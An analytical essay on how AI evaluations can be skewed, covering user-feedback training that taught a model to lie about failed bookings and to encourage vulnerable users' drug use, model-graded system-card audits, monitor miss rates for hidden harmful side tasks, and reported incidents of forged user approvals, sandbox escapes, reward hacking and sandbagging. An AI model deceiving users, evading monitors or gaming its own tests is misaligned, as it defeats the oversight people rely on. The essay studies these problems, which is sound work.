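A model usually knows nothing about a paid rater, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user asks for help booking a trip, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when they were told about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip, such as by mentioning the weather in New York.

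In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. The prompts included hints that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result was the same without such hints.

On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this model scored the same after training as before. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a model misleads all of them but nobody else, its overall rate of misconduct is 2%, and it is zero in any test that includes no vulnerable users.

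Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the model's false claims of successful bookings, but the model then talked more users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

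Both studies used models with at most 27 billion parameters, all more than two years old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The incentive remains, though, and Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on user feedback has already caused problems in products. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had liked it.

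### Rating advice in hindsight

Suppose a shopping assistant tells a customer that a camera is waterproof when it isn't. The customer will probably rate the advice highly if asked immediately, but will rate it much lower after swimming with the camera.

If $U$ is how much the purchase is worth to the customer, the two ratings are roughly

$$r_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{what the advice made them believe}],$$
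$$r_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{what then happened}].$$

An assistant that recommends cameras can improve a user's judgement of its advice by saying something untrue. To improve the user's outcome, it has to affect what happens, and the easiest way is usually to recommend a better camera.

Waiting for real consequences would make training very slow, so *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated future before they rate the AI's advice. In three simulated advisory tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced significantly more useful advice than training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied.

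Nobody has lived through these simulated consequences, which weakens them as evidence. If the language model that writes the simulation also wrongly describes the camera as waterproof, the simulated swim will go well and the bad advice will get a high rating. A system that learned what the simulator gets wrong could exploit the simulator just as it could exploit a human rater. *RLHS* also acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss consequences that develop over several stages. Training on simulated hindsight may still be a good idea, but an evaluator who wants an independent signal has to find out what happened to real customers.

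### Developers and the clock

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a METR trial that collected both judgements and outcomes. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. The trial measured

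$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1.$$

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. $S$ was actually +19% (95% range +2% to +39%), so they took longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of 39% and 38%, which were even less accurate than the developers' forecast.

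The measured times also came from the developers, who reported from experience how long they had worked on each task, with screen recordings as a check. But to say how much time AI had saved them, they had to imagine doing the same task without it. The coin flip made this unnecessary because it provided similar tasks done without AI for comparison.

Recordings of 74 tasks showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. One participant wrote on LessWrong, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that the result had made them less confident in their own feeling of being faster. They also worried that people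 would read too much into the result.

The slowdown the trial found is out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on large projects they knew unusually well. But the trial is still good evidence that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

### Who stays in the study

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI appeared to cut task time by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that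 would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

If $\tau_i$ is the share of time that AI saves on task $i$, and $s_i$ is the chance that a developer submits the task, a trial of equally long tasks measures about

$$\hat\tau = \frac{\sum_i s_i \tau_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

Suppose AI saves 5% on 70 tasks and 60% on another 30. The true average is 21.5%. If developers hold back half of the 30, the trial will measure 14.7%, and if they hold back all of them, 5%. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way won't correct this error.

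The coin flip still gives a fair comparison for the tasks that developers submit. Abandoning tasks after the flip is worse, because it makes the two groups different. Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If people working without AI mainly abandon the hardest tasks, the tasks they finish will look quick, and AI will look less useful than it is.

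Nothing suggests that the AI tools were trying to influence the trial. But a system that learns from satisfaction scores could benefit from the same effect in the opposite direction. If it serves some users so badly that they leave, the average score among those who remain will rise. Evaluators can guard against this by following everyone who started using the system, including those who stopped.

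METR has also tried choosing the task for participants. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design meant that participants couldn't hold back an awkward task and didn't have to work without AI. But it also means the pilot only compares two models on a single task, and doesn't show how much either one helps in ordinary work.

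### Patients in Nairobi

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tried to measure how AI affects patients. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, had built AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit and respond with green, yellow or red. If the response was red, the clinician had to read a warning before continuing, but could then ignore it. In each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians access to the tool. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits.

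A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing that the tool existed. After an introductory month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. That is about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. The reduction in treatment errors was even larger when language models rated the notes.

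The patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group ($p = 0.234$). Penda had no report from about 61% of patients in each group. The difference would disappear if 4.6% of the patients without reports in the AI group, and 4.3% of those in the other group, were not feeling better.

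The study was also too small to detect a difference of this size reliably. It would have needed reports from roughly 24,000 patients in each group, about three times as many as it had. Most patients in both groups recovered within days, so better care could change this measure only a little.

Another possible reason for the mismatch is that the doctors rated notes, not patients. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore be only in the notes. The largest reduction in errors, 32%, was in taking the patient's history, which raters can judge only from what the clinician wrote down. Hiding the groups from the doctors couldn't prevent this, because the tool had already affected the notes they read. But clinicians with the tool also prescribed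 the wrong medication less often, which better note-taking can't easily explain.

Some apparent outcomes turned out to be closer to judgements. Of the patients who raters said had received inappropriate medication, 7.9% later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they felt they had got the medicine they needed. A system that learned to keep patients from going elsewhere might therefore learn to recommend unnecessary antibiotics.

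### Costs that fall elsewhere

A system can also improve the measured outcome by making something else worse. In the Nairobi study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. A clinician who sees patients one after another could therefore see about 3.7 an hour instead of 4.6. The extra time may well be worthwhile, but patients who give up waiting will not appear in the error rates.

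METR's first developer trial shows that the choice of outcome can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. When developers could use AI, tasks took 19% longer, but developers produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. An evaluator who counted lines would have reported a large productivity gain.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern in 300 million records of coding, task tracking and meetings from 718 companies. The records came from a platform that companies use to analyse their engineers' work. Coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into finished software. Agents moved some of the work to code reviewers, who took longer, commented more and sent a larger share of the code back for changes.

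This can happen without the agent intending it, but an agent rewarded for coding speed would have a reason to encourage it, since reviewers' time doesn't count against its score. Evaluators can make this harder by choosing several outcomes in advance, including some for people who don't use the system.

### Changing what people want

A system can influence even a sensible outcome measure, such as whether people got what they wanted, by changing what they want. The recommendation system in Everitt and colleagues' diagram could get clicks by shifting its users' opinions. If surveyed afterward, those users would sincerely report being satisfied.

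*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning to let a person's preferences, $\theta_t$, change over time, partly because of what the AI does. The value of an action $a$ in a situation $s$, $R_{\theta}(s,a)$, depends on the preferences $\theta$, so an evaluator has to decide whether to use the preferences the person had before the AI influenced them, those they have now, or those they will have later.

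Suppose someone wants to learn the piano and values a year of practice at 10 and a year of watching short videos at 2. An app could help them practise, or it could instead gradually change their preferences until they value the videos at 12. Helping them practise is better by their original preferences (10 against 2), but getting them hooked on videos is better by their final preferences (12 against 10).

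Always using the original preferences would solve this case but create other problems. Someone who dislikes classical music might come to love it through good teaching, but by their original preferences the lessons would be a waste of time. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each one either allows influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious. It also finds that how far ahead a system plans affects its incentive to influence people, but adjusting this solves only part of the problem.

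Assuming that people's preferences don't change is also convenient for evaluators, who usually ask people only once, at the end of a trial, whether they are satisfied. If evaluators also recorded at the start what people hoped to gain, they could at least see whether those preferences had changed. Someone would still have to judge whether the change was good, and the person's own opinion can't settle that because the system may have influenced it.

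### Random assignment and other people's records

Random assignment protects an evaluation against some of this. Before the coin flip, the two groups differ only by chance, and the AI system can't influence the coin. The difference between their average outcomes,

$$\bar{Y}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{no AI}},$$

therefore estimates what access to the system caused. Keeping everyone in their assigned group preserves this advantage. Korom and colleagues did so by counting a visit in the AI group even if the clinician ignored every warning.

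But the system can influence everything that happens after the flip, including who drops out, what people write down and what they come to want. If it recognises the trial, it can also behave better until the trial ends, as in any other test.

Records that someone else keeps for another purpose add a different protection. Chen and Stratton's study used data that a platform had collected to help companies manage engineers, so it did not rely on coding agents to report how well they had done. Such records still contain events that agents help to produce, such as code changes. The study compared firms that adopted AI at different times, which is weaker than random assignment because firms choose when to adopt it and may do so just when their work is changing for other reasons. Random assignment and independent records work best together, as in a trial that assigns access at random and takes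 its outcomes from a register that neither the system nor its developer can edit.

Whoever keeps the records may also have an interest in the result. OpenAI funded the Nairobi study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Korom and colleagues published the patients' inconclusive results alongside the favourable ones, but readers still have to take more on trust from the partners than they would from an outside team.

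Anthropic controlled most of the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the removed material, so readers at least know which conclusions they can't check.

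## How far published evaluations rely on the models being evaluated

For most leading models, the developer produces the evidence that outside reviewers such as METR examine, and publishes it in a system card. Developers now use AI models to produce much of this evidence. In July, for example, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date based on its automated behavioural audit, a test in which AI models ask the questions and score the answers.

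### Who grades the evidence

Anthropic's system card of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Its alignment section is detailed enough to count the pieces of evidence by who or what scored them. Each numbered subsection that reports results counts as one piece, except that the whole automated audit counts once because one procedure produced all its scores. Each piece is classified by who or what first turned the record into a score or a flag. If a model flagged cases and people later reviewed them, the piece still counts as scored by the model, because the reviewers saw only the flagged cases.

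| Who grades first | Pieces | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluated model | 0 | – |
| Another Claude model | 7 | The automated audit; awareness of graders in training; cheating and lying in training; activations; two tests of hiding a harmful side task; the draft assessment itself |
| A grader the section doesn't name | 5 | Monitoring of work inside Anthropic; honesty under pressure; silent use of leaked answers; sandbagging; control over reasoning text |
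| An answer key or simple arithmetic | 3 | Factual questions; leniency towards Claude; actions taken very rarely |
| Anthropic's staff | 1 | Reward hacking in computer-use training |
| An outside tester | 1 | Reading files outside a sandbox |
| Another developer's model | 0 | – |

In 16 of the 17 pieces, the evaluated model or an earlier version of it produced the behaviour. The exception is a review in which Claude Mythos 5 compared a draft of the assessment with Anthropic's internal discussions.

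Several placements are debatable. People reviewed the findings about activations after Claude had sorted them, so that piece could be counted as graded by the staff. In the leniency test, the evaluated model gives grades, but these are the behaviour under study, and the result is a difference between averages. The count depends most on who the unnamed graders are. In the tests of hidden side tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the monitor with the prompt Anthropic uses for monitoring its own agents, so a Claude model probably does that monitoring too. Claude grades 12 of the 17 pieces if all five unnamed graders are Claude models, and six if none of them is and the findings about activations are counted under the staff.

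The count also gives every piece the same weight, even though the card's main conclusion, that Mythos 5.1 behaves slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5, comes from the audit, which is only one of the 17 pieces. The November card for Mythos 5.2 appears to have a similar structure. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the card's sections on the audit, training, pilot use, model internals and tests by UK AISI.

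OpenAI's evidence for GPT-6 Astra includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluated models produced the behaviour, and software must have done most of the flagging at that scale. Google's experiment for Gemini 4 Argon, in which pressure on the reasoning text made hacks harder to see, is a separate case because the behaviour came from a small training run and not from the released model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the three companies more fully and looks at how far outsiders can verify each company's cards.

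### Inside an automated audit

An audit session starts from a short scenario description. Anthropic has about 2,100 of these, most of them handwritten. They cover attempts at misuse, routine work, and chances for the model to misbehave on its own initiative.

An investigator model receives the description and creates a scenario for the target, the model under test. It writes the target's system prompt, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. It can also write part of the target's response to see how the target continues, or rewind a conversation and try something else, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. In some sessions the target works with real tools on an isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's internal code.

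A judge model then reads each transcript and scores the target on several dozen qualities, such as deception, flattery and warmth, on a scale up to 10. It scores nearly every transcript on every quality, so a conversation about personal finance gets a score for political propaganda. Anthropic says the average scores are hard to interpret on their own and useful mainly for comparing models.

For Mythos 5.1, the investigators were Mythos 5 and a version of it without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Mythos 5 was also the judge. Each target went through about 4,100 sessions.

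The target can influence its score by behaving well when it suspects a test, or by writing something that persuades the judge. The investigator can also influence the score because it determines which situations anyone observes. If it stopped a promising line of questioning too early, the record would be accurate but show only good behaviour, so the judge would find no problems.

Running more sessions doesn't correct a biased judge. If $\bar{t}$ is the average score the target deserves, $b$ the judge's bias and $\bar{e}$ the average random error, the published score is

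$$\bar{s} = \bar{t} + b + \bar{e}.$$

If scores typically vary by 2 points between sessions, averaging over 4,100 independent sessions reduces the random error to about 0.03 points. A bias of 0.1 points would be about three times as large. The error bars in a system card cover the random error $\bar{e}$ but not the bias $b$. Comparing two models removes the bias only if the judge is equally lenient towards both.

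### Faults of model judges

Anthropic directly measures whether a model judges transcripts more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. Its researchers show the model transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, attributing them to Claude in one condition and to a different company's model in another. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to be clearly more lenient towards Claude, by 0.1 points out of 10.

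That effect is small, and it doesn't change the results of the September audit, because the judge there was Mythos 5. It would matter if Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to judge its successors. The test also changes only the label. A judge that favored Claude's style, or applied the same standards as Claude for what is acceptable, would give the same score under both labels, so the test would miss that bias.

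Judges also miss harmful actions, and LinuxArena, which Redwood Research developed with the company EquiStamp, measures how often. An agent is instructed to do ordinary work on a real Linux machine and also to do something harmful, such as stealing a password, without alerting a monitor. The monitor, Opus 4.8, reads the whole transcript, including the agent's reasoning. With extended thinking off, Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task in about half of its attempts and did so unnoticed in about 22% of all attempts, so the monitor missed a little under half of the completed tasks. With extended thinking on, Mythos 5.1 completed the task unnoticed in 13% of attempts.

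These rates come from prompts that researchers selected because they made the agent hard to catch, so the monitor would presumably miss less in ordinary use. But Opus 4.8 also looked for cheating in Mythos 5.1's training, where it found successful cheating in about 0.06% of episodes in a large group of coding tasks. If it missed some of the cheating, the true rate is higher.

An older model can also be too weak to check a newer one. Anthropic used older models to search computer-use tasks for loopholes before adding the tasks to training. Mythos 5.1 then found loopholes that the older models had missed. Some tasks showed a login screen without supplying a password, and training rewarded the model for guessing one. Staff noticed this by reading transcripts. A later check found that about half of the computer-use tasks either rewarded hacking or left room for it.

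Using two judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. If each misses a share $m$ of misconduct and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

If two judges each miss 20% of cases, they would both miss 4% if their errors were independent, but 12% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Models from the same family are likely to have correlated errors because they are trained on similar data towards similar aims, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions. Using a judge from another company should lower the correlation, though probably not to zero, since models from three companies missed some of the same terms in Schwartz's physics calculation.

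However, Claude models do report misconduct by other Claude models. Anthropic's automated monitoring of its own staff's sessions found that in one case, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something and passed the check by supplying a quotation the user had never written. In another case, a subagent refused to post a code review without direct orders from a person, so Fable 5.1 started another subagent with a message written as if it came from that person. An automatic safeguard blocked the command. Such workarounds appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

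The incidents are good evidence because a reader can see exactly what the model did, and the forged approval is a clear case of fabrication. The 0.01% figure is weaker evidence because it also depends on what the monitoring missed.

### Claude's review of its own assessment

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review a near-final draft of the September alignment section. The model had access to many of the company's internal chat channels, could send subagents to look for evidence, and had to report whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. It called the draft accurate and "unusually candid".

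It also had reservations. Staff had internally grouped the card's one sandbox incident with two other observations, which the card mentioned only in aggregate. The list of the audit's blind spots also left out some that staff had identified. Anthropic replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe the two observations, and that the missing blind spots mainly concerned behaviour too rare to measure in any feasible number of sessions.

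The criticisms are more useful than the praise because Anthropic had to answer them, and a reader can judge the answers. The praise would have been the same whether the reviewing model was honest or biased toward protecting its successor. The review also compares the draft with what Anthropic's staff believed, so it could not reveal a fault that all of them had missed. Anthropic's August Risk Report contains a similar review by Claude, as does an earlier system card.

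### When Opus 4.6 debugged its own tests

A model can have even more influence if it works on the test software. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems when time was short. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the systems meant to measure it.

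Someone who debugs a test can change most of the steps that produce its scores, including how the test works, which failed runs the software discards as technical errors, and how a script calculates the average. Nothing suggests that Opus 4.6 tampered with any of these.

Anthropic judged the risk small for this model because its alignment assessment had found a low rate of misaligned behaviour. This reasoning is partly circular, since the assessment would also have looked reassuring if the model had successfully tampered with the tests. So a good result from software the model has edited is weaker evidence than the same result from untouched software.

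The argument is more circular the more it relies on tests that used software the model had worked on. UK AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, also examined Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's debugging sessions should not have given the model access to their software. But Anthropic learned little from Apollo's tests because the model so often recognised them. Anthropic's conclusion therefore had some independent support, but less than one might expect from three outside testers.

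People might also have noticed a suspicious change to the code, but even ordinary bugs can easily go unnoticed. The security company Gray Swan recently found a mistake in results it had supplied for earlier cards. A default setting had changed, so runs published as "without thinking" had used thinking. A deliberate change of the same size might have been just as hard to spot.

The September card for Mythos 5.1 has no corresponding section, so readers can't tell whether the practice has stopped, continued under stricter rules or become too routine to report. The last seems quite possible. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Some of that work presumably involves evaluations.

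This estimate has the same problem, because it uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. A rater that gives Claude too much credit would inflate the 26%, but a constant bias can't easily explain the rise from under 1% unless Anthropic also changed the rater or the kind of work it rated. METR's outside assessment in the autumn instead measured the speed of AI research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR put it at about 1.9 times the normal rate, and possibly up to three times. Both findings suggest that Claude does a substantial amount of research, but METR relied on Anthropic for much of its evidence.

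The alignment assessment also supports later decisions. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and the assessment is one of four grounds for this claim. The others are experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, and the way the company trained these models. A fault in the assessment would weaken the argument but not invalidate it. The other grounds also have gaps, since a new model may differ from earlier ones in ways that matter.

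### Training until the test passes

Even a test that no model has touched loses value if the developer keeps using it to guide training. Suppose a test exposes a fault, the developer retrains the model, and the cycle repeats until the model passes. Every model that reaches release has then passed. If $\text{pass}$ is the final result,

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned}) = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not aligned}) = 1,$$

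and the pass tells a reader nothing about which kind of model this is.

The training may still have improved the model. Suppose 100 models have the same fault and all fail a test for it. Retraining fixes 60 of them and teaches the other 40 to avoid the fault only in situations like the test. All 100 now pass, so the original test can't identify the 40 that are still faulty, but a new test built differently could.

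As with a probe, this can happen without training directly on the test, if a developer reads the results, adds training examples for the worst ones and tests again. Anthropic tests its models throughout the later stages of training. It says that, apart from marked exceptions, its alignment evaluations don't use the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as training, and that many cover behaviour it doesn't directly train on. This precaution prevents a model from memorising the test, but it doesn't stop the developer from choosing the training that produces good scores.

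After the problems with login screens in its computer-use tasks, Anthropic built an evaluation for password guessing, and every Claude model it tested tried to guess in 100% of runs. Anthropic rightly removed the faulty tasks from future training and added new ones that discourage hacking. But if the next model scores well on the password test, that will mainly show that the company fixed a fault it already knew about. To find out whether the model has become less willing to break rules in general, evaluators would need to test it in a situation that nobody considered when designing the new training.

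OpenAI updated the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. According to the change log, the new text clarifies which evaluations OpenAI had built after training, and how a honeypot test relates to training and to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also warns in the update that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

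This information affects how much we can conclude from the results. If a developer trains a model not to repeat an incident and then tests it on something similar, a good result shows that the model learned to avoid that kind of incident, but not necessarily that it is safer in general. The simulation with 54,000 Codex tasks leaves the same doubt. Severe flags fell by half, but less severe ones stayed about as common. The model may have become safer where it matters most, or training may have targeted the behaviour most likely to trigger a severe flag.

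Selection does less harm in tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training and counted the highest score any of them reached, so a lucky low score could not make the model look safer. Most of its September alignment results come from the final version alone. A developer could do the same for alignment by reporting the worst result from any late version, and also reporting how often each test led it to change the training.

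### What people can check

The best argument for model judges is that no team could read all the transcripts before a release. Anthropic's September assessment generated tens of thousands of them, and one audit session can contain dozens of conversations. Without model judges, Anthropic would have to run far fewer tests, and rare misconduct would be even harder to find.

People can check a sample instead. Anthropic says experts read hundreds of transcripts, which they chose in various ways. Reading the transcripts a judge has flagged takes little effort and reveals false alarms, but finding missed cases requires people to read transcripts the judge has cleared. If 1% of those contain misconduct, a person who reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. If 0.1% do, the chance is 26%. The person also has to recognise the misconduct, which gets harder as the work becomes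 more technical.

Anthropic also replies that it uses several kinds of evidence. The audit tests the model in unusual staged situations, internal monitoring covers real work, and the study of activations doesn't depend on what the model writes. These methods sometimes give usefully different results. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, the model's reasoning text showed it trying to satisfy a grader at the expense of the task in about 0.1% of training episodes. A tool that translates activations into words found signs of this in about 0.5%, although Anthropic considered some of those cases harmless.

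Reading activations found more than reading text did, but a Claude-based investigator also does much of the work of interpreting the activations. In the September card, the investigator looked for places where the activations differed from what the model had written, and Claude then grouped the findings for people to review. The two methods therefore differ more in their signals than in their graders. Having people or another company's model interpret a random sample would show whether the choice of grader changes the result.

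People make the final decision, and they may rely on impressions when the tests stop being informative. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the limits of the benchmarks Anthropic used to rule out dangerous levels of research ability, so the company relied mainly on qualitative judgement and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Such judgements can be sound, but outsiders can't rerun them. Writing as thezvi in February, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model but thought the process was breaking down. In November he wrote that such marginal decisions are still "a function of vibes", while tentatively agreeing with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low.

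### Outside tests and reviews

Outside evaluators have found problems that Anthropic's own tests missed. An external testing partner ran Fable 5.1 in a sealed-off environment with access to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it wasn't supposed to see. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, partly because the model hadn't hidden its actions or changed anything outside the test. It also acknowledged that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, had caught this incident and the more serious recent cybersecurity incidents.

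The terms of access affect what an outside test measures. Anthropic now requires external evaluators to leave on the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and some of these classifiers pass requests to an older model. In one Gray Swan test of whether hidden instructions could hijack coding agents, the older model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1. The attackers succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts, but in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall figure is useful to customers, who would get the same mixture of models, but nearly useless for judging Fable 5.1 alone.

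Outside testers also face the problem of models that recognise tests. Transformer quotes Apollo Research's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Apollo's independence made this conclusion easier to trust, but it couldn't make the test more informative. Transformer also quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that it would probably not catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

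Developers can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025. VentureBeat reported that both found reasoning models fairly resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. A rival uses its own staff, tools and models as judges. It also has a commercial interest in the result, though a different one from the developer's.

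A review of a risk report instead checks whether the developer's conclusions follow from the evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

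Anthropic also shared an unredacted report for Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly but could have analysed some of it further. After Anthropic revised the report, METR (2026) reviewed the new version and included an appendix on how its review had changed. METR (2026) used the same procedure in May for Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research. In both cases, it promised to publish another review if the final public text differed in ways that affected its opinions.

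This is much better than asking readers to trust a redacted document. But a reviewer who starts from the developer's scores also inherits their errors. If a model judge missed the same kind of deception in all 4,100 audit sessions, the reviewer would see consistently good results and a valid argument based on them.

METR has also collected its own evidence inside Anthropic, where a METR researcher with access to internal systems spent weeks playing a misbehaving AI agent. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that it would be very hard for current models, whose written reasoning can be monitored, to do the same. That conclusion will need rechecking as models come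 to need less written reasoning.

In February and March 2026, METR carried out a broader pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment went further. Both an outside evaluator's access and what it can tell the public depend on a new agreement each time.
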